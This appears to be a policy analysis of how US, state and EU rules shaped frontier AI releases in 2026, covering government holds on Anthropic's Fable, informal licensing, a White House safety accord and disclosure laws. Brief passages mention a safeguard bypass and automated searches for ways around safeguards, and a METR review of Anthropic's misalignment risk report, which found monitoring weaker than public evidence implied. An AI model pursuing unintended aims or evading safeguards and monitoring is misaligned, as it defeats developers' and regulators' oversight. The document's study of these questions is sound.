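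Neither case shows that better safeguards lead to a faster release. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards on Fable were extraordinarily strong, yet the model was unavailable for 19 days. Good safety infrastructure may have helped Anthropic restore access sooner, since a company without people who could quickly train and test a new classifier might have waited longer. But nobody can check this against a similar company that lacked such staff.

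OpenAI was working with officials before its launch. It lost less time than Anthropic and could keep serving its approved partners throughout. Other developers might reasonably conclude that they should involve the government early. That may improve safety if officials find real problems, but it could also lead companies to compete on "regulatory positioning" instead of technical merit, as Castro fears.

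### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now controls releases much as a licensing agency would, by setting the standards, influencing who gets early access and deciding when the public can have a model. No single step amounts to a licence, but any government request made after the export controls on Anthropic carries an implicit threat.

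Reddy adds in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers have commercial reasons to take part even without a threat. The government helps choose who gets early access to covered models, so taking part gives a developer a competitive advantage. The test for whether a model is covered is classified, so a developer can only find out by asking the government.

The administration rejects this description. When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, which made that position harder to defend. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s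 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

The government's action against Anthropic resembled a product recall, because it came after Fable was on sale and responded to a particular bypass. OpenAI's case was much closer to licensing, since the company held back its general release while the government tested the model. Neither developer had the protections that a good licensing law would provide, such as a published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal.

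The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to create that power, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Without such limits, a president could choose which political party got early access to a new model.

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the president's AI task force, defends the informal approach. He argued in an interview with Curi (2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*) that rigid legislation could become obsolete almost immediately. This objection is serious for a product that changes every few weeks, but a law can set out a procedure and let an agency update the technical thresholds.

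### The unpublished framework

The agencies were due to finish their framework for voluntary reviews by 1 August. On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a draft with officials in Washington. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warnings that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. By October, the voluntary reviews had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi.

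Some secrecy about the test is reasonable, but a company deciding whether to spend $100 million on safeguards needs to know what the safeguards must achieve. It could know that without seeing the test questions.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware, for which the government publishes the technical thresholds but keeps its assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes a similar split for AI, along with written reasons, an appeal and yearly statistics on how long reviews take.

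She would also let a developer release its model when the review period ends unless officials invoke a specific legal power. This would prevent indefinite delays, but the rule would be weakest when reviewers were busiest, as would OpenAI's blueprint.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to prevent their systems from hacking others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

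The original text had no deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to some in early December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By 31 December 2026,** each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

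These commitments could lead companies to build some safety infrastructure, but companies could also comply in appearance only. A company can hire an auditor in December without giving it access to anything important, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start before the minimum standards are due. Under the accord, they will assess whether systems work as their designers intended, which is a weaker test than whether those intentions were safe.

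Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to boards will have serious consequences under securities law, according to Curi. The likely reason is that directors who receive a bad audit can't safely tell investors that everything is fine. But securities law protects shareholders, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. The reported terms also don't let a company with a good audit release its models sooner.

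### State laws and the EU's rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change counts as one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

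New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

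These laws don't make updates wait for approval, so regulators can't use them to reward safety with faster approval. The laws may still encourage some competition on safety if customers read the published documents. But as ARI points out, no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, so a developer can publish a weak framework and follow it.

The EU places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

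The code has the most useful rule for updates. A developer that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. If more training, new tools or longer reasoning would seriously undermine that explanation, the developer must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the change. Smaller updates can go out immediately. The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval, though it may have to defend its judgement later.

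The code also offers a small reward. Developers normally have to arrange independent evaluations of these models, but they can skip this for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed in full. This saves time on modest updates, but a much more capable model will seldom qualify, even if its developer is careful.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Four months is too short a time to know whether the threat of these powers has changed developers' behaviour.

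| Rules | What a developer must do for an update | Whether better safety brings faster release |
|---|---|---|
| US order and framework | Unpublished; known reviews concern major releases | No published way to earn it |
| White House accord | Nothing specified | No |
| State laws | In California, publish a report for a substantial modification | No, because there is no approval to wait for |
| EU rules and code | Reassess the risks first if the change undermines the old explanation | Slightly, for models no riskier than one already assessed |

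### What developers did on their own

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if it could not meet its safety conditions. ARI finds that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their safety commitments over the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. Disclosure laws like California's would reveal such a change but not prevent it. If regulators give a company a fast route because of its policies, they should make those policies binding for as long as it uses the route.

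In a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, critics cited the February decision, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement could make customers and investors more demanding, but it does not compare Anthropic's safety practices with those of its rivals, so a developer could look safer than Anthropic by promising less.

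Twelve days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on increasing AI's capabilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

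Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, at most about 7% of a six-week pause. One plausible reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue. The estimate comes from a forecasting model and measures only the delay to dangerous capabilities, so six weeks of security work could still make Anthropic's next model safer.

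### Whether a developer's own account is enough

Process approval depends on knowing how well a developer finds and controls its own risks. Anthropic reports on this in its risk report, where it claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (their pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined the claim in its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

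METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

For a regulator considering process approval, it matters whether a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage. If so, the next version may not be safe even if the developer follows the same process. The regulator could reasonably use Anthropic's report to permit updates that leave dangerous capabilities unchanged, but it would need new evidence before permitting a much more capable model.

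METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied, so a regulator relying on published reports would have formed too favourable a view. Still, it is encouraging that Anthropic let outsiders see unflattering evidence and that METR could publish its criticism. A fast route should require such access instead of relying on the developer's goodwill.

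### What regulation caused

The clearest effects of government action were delays. Without the export controls, Anthropic would almost certainly have kept Fable on sale in June, and OpenAI said it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The new Fable classifier was very likely a response to government pressure too, since Anthropic considered the original bypass minor.

The causes of other safety work are harder to separate. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for ways around its own safeguards. Both companies were already talking to the government by then, but they also had to protect their reputations and keep criminals from misusing their models, so they might have done much of this work anyway.

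Anthropic chose to drop its pause commitments in February, and no known order forced it to delay training in November. It may have been responding to critics, its planned stock market listing or the possibility of more government action, but the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

The record also does not show whether the summer's delays prevented any attacks. Amazon's technique may have posed little danger, as Anthropic argued, and attackers had other models to choose from. To judge later reviews, researchers would need to know when each one began, how serious the problems were and when the developer could release the model. They could then check whether developers with fewer serious problems waited less. Reviews are known to cover only three developers so far, so collecting enough cases could take years.
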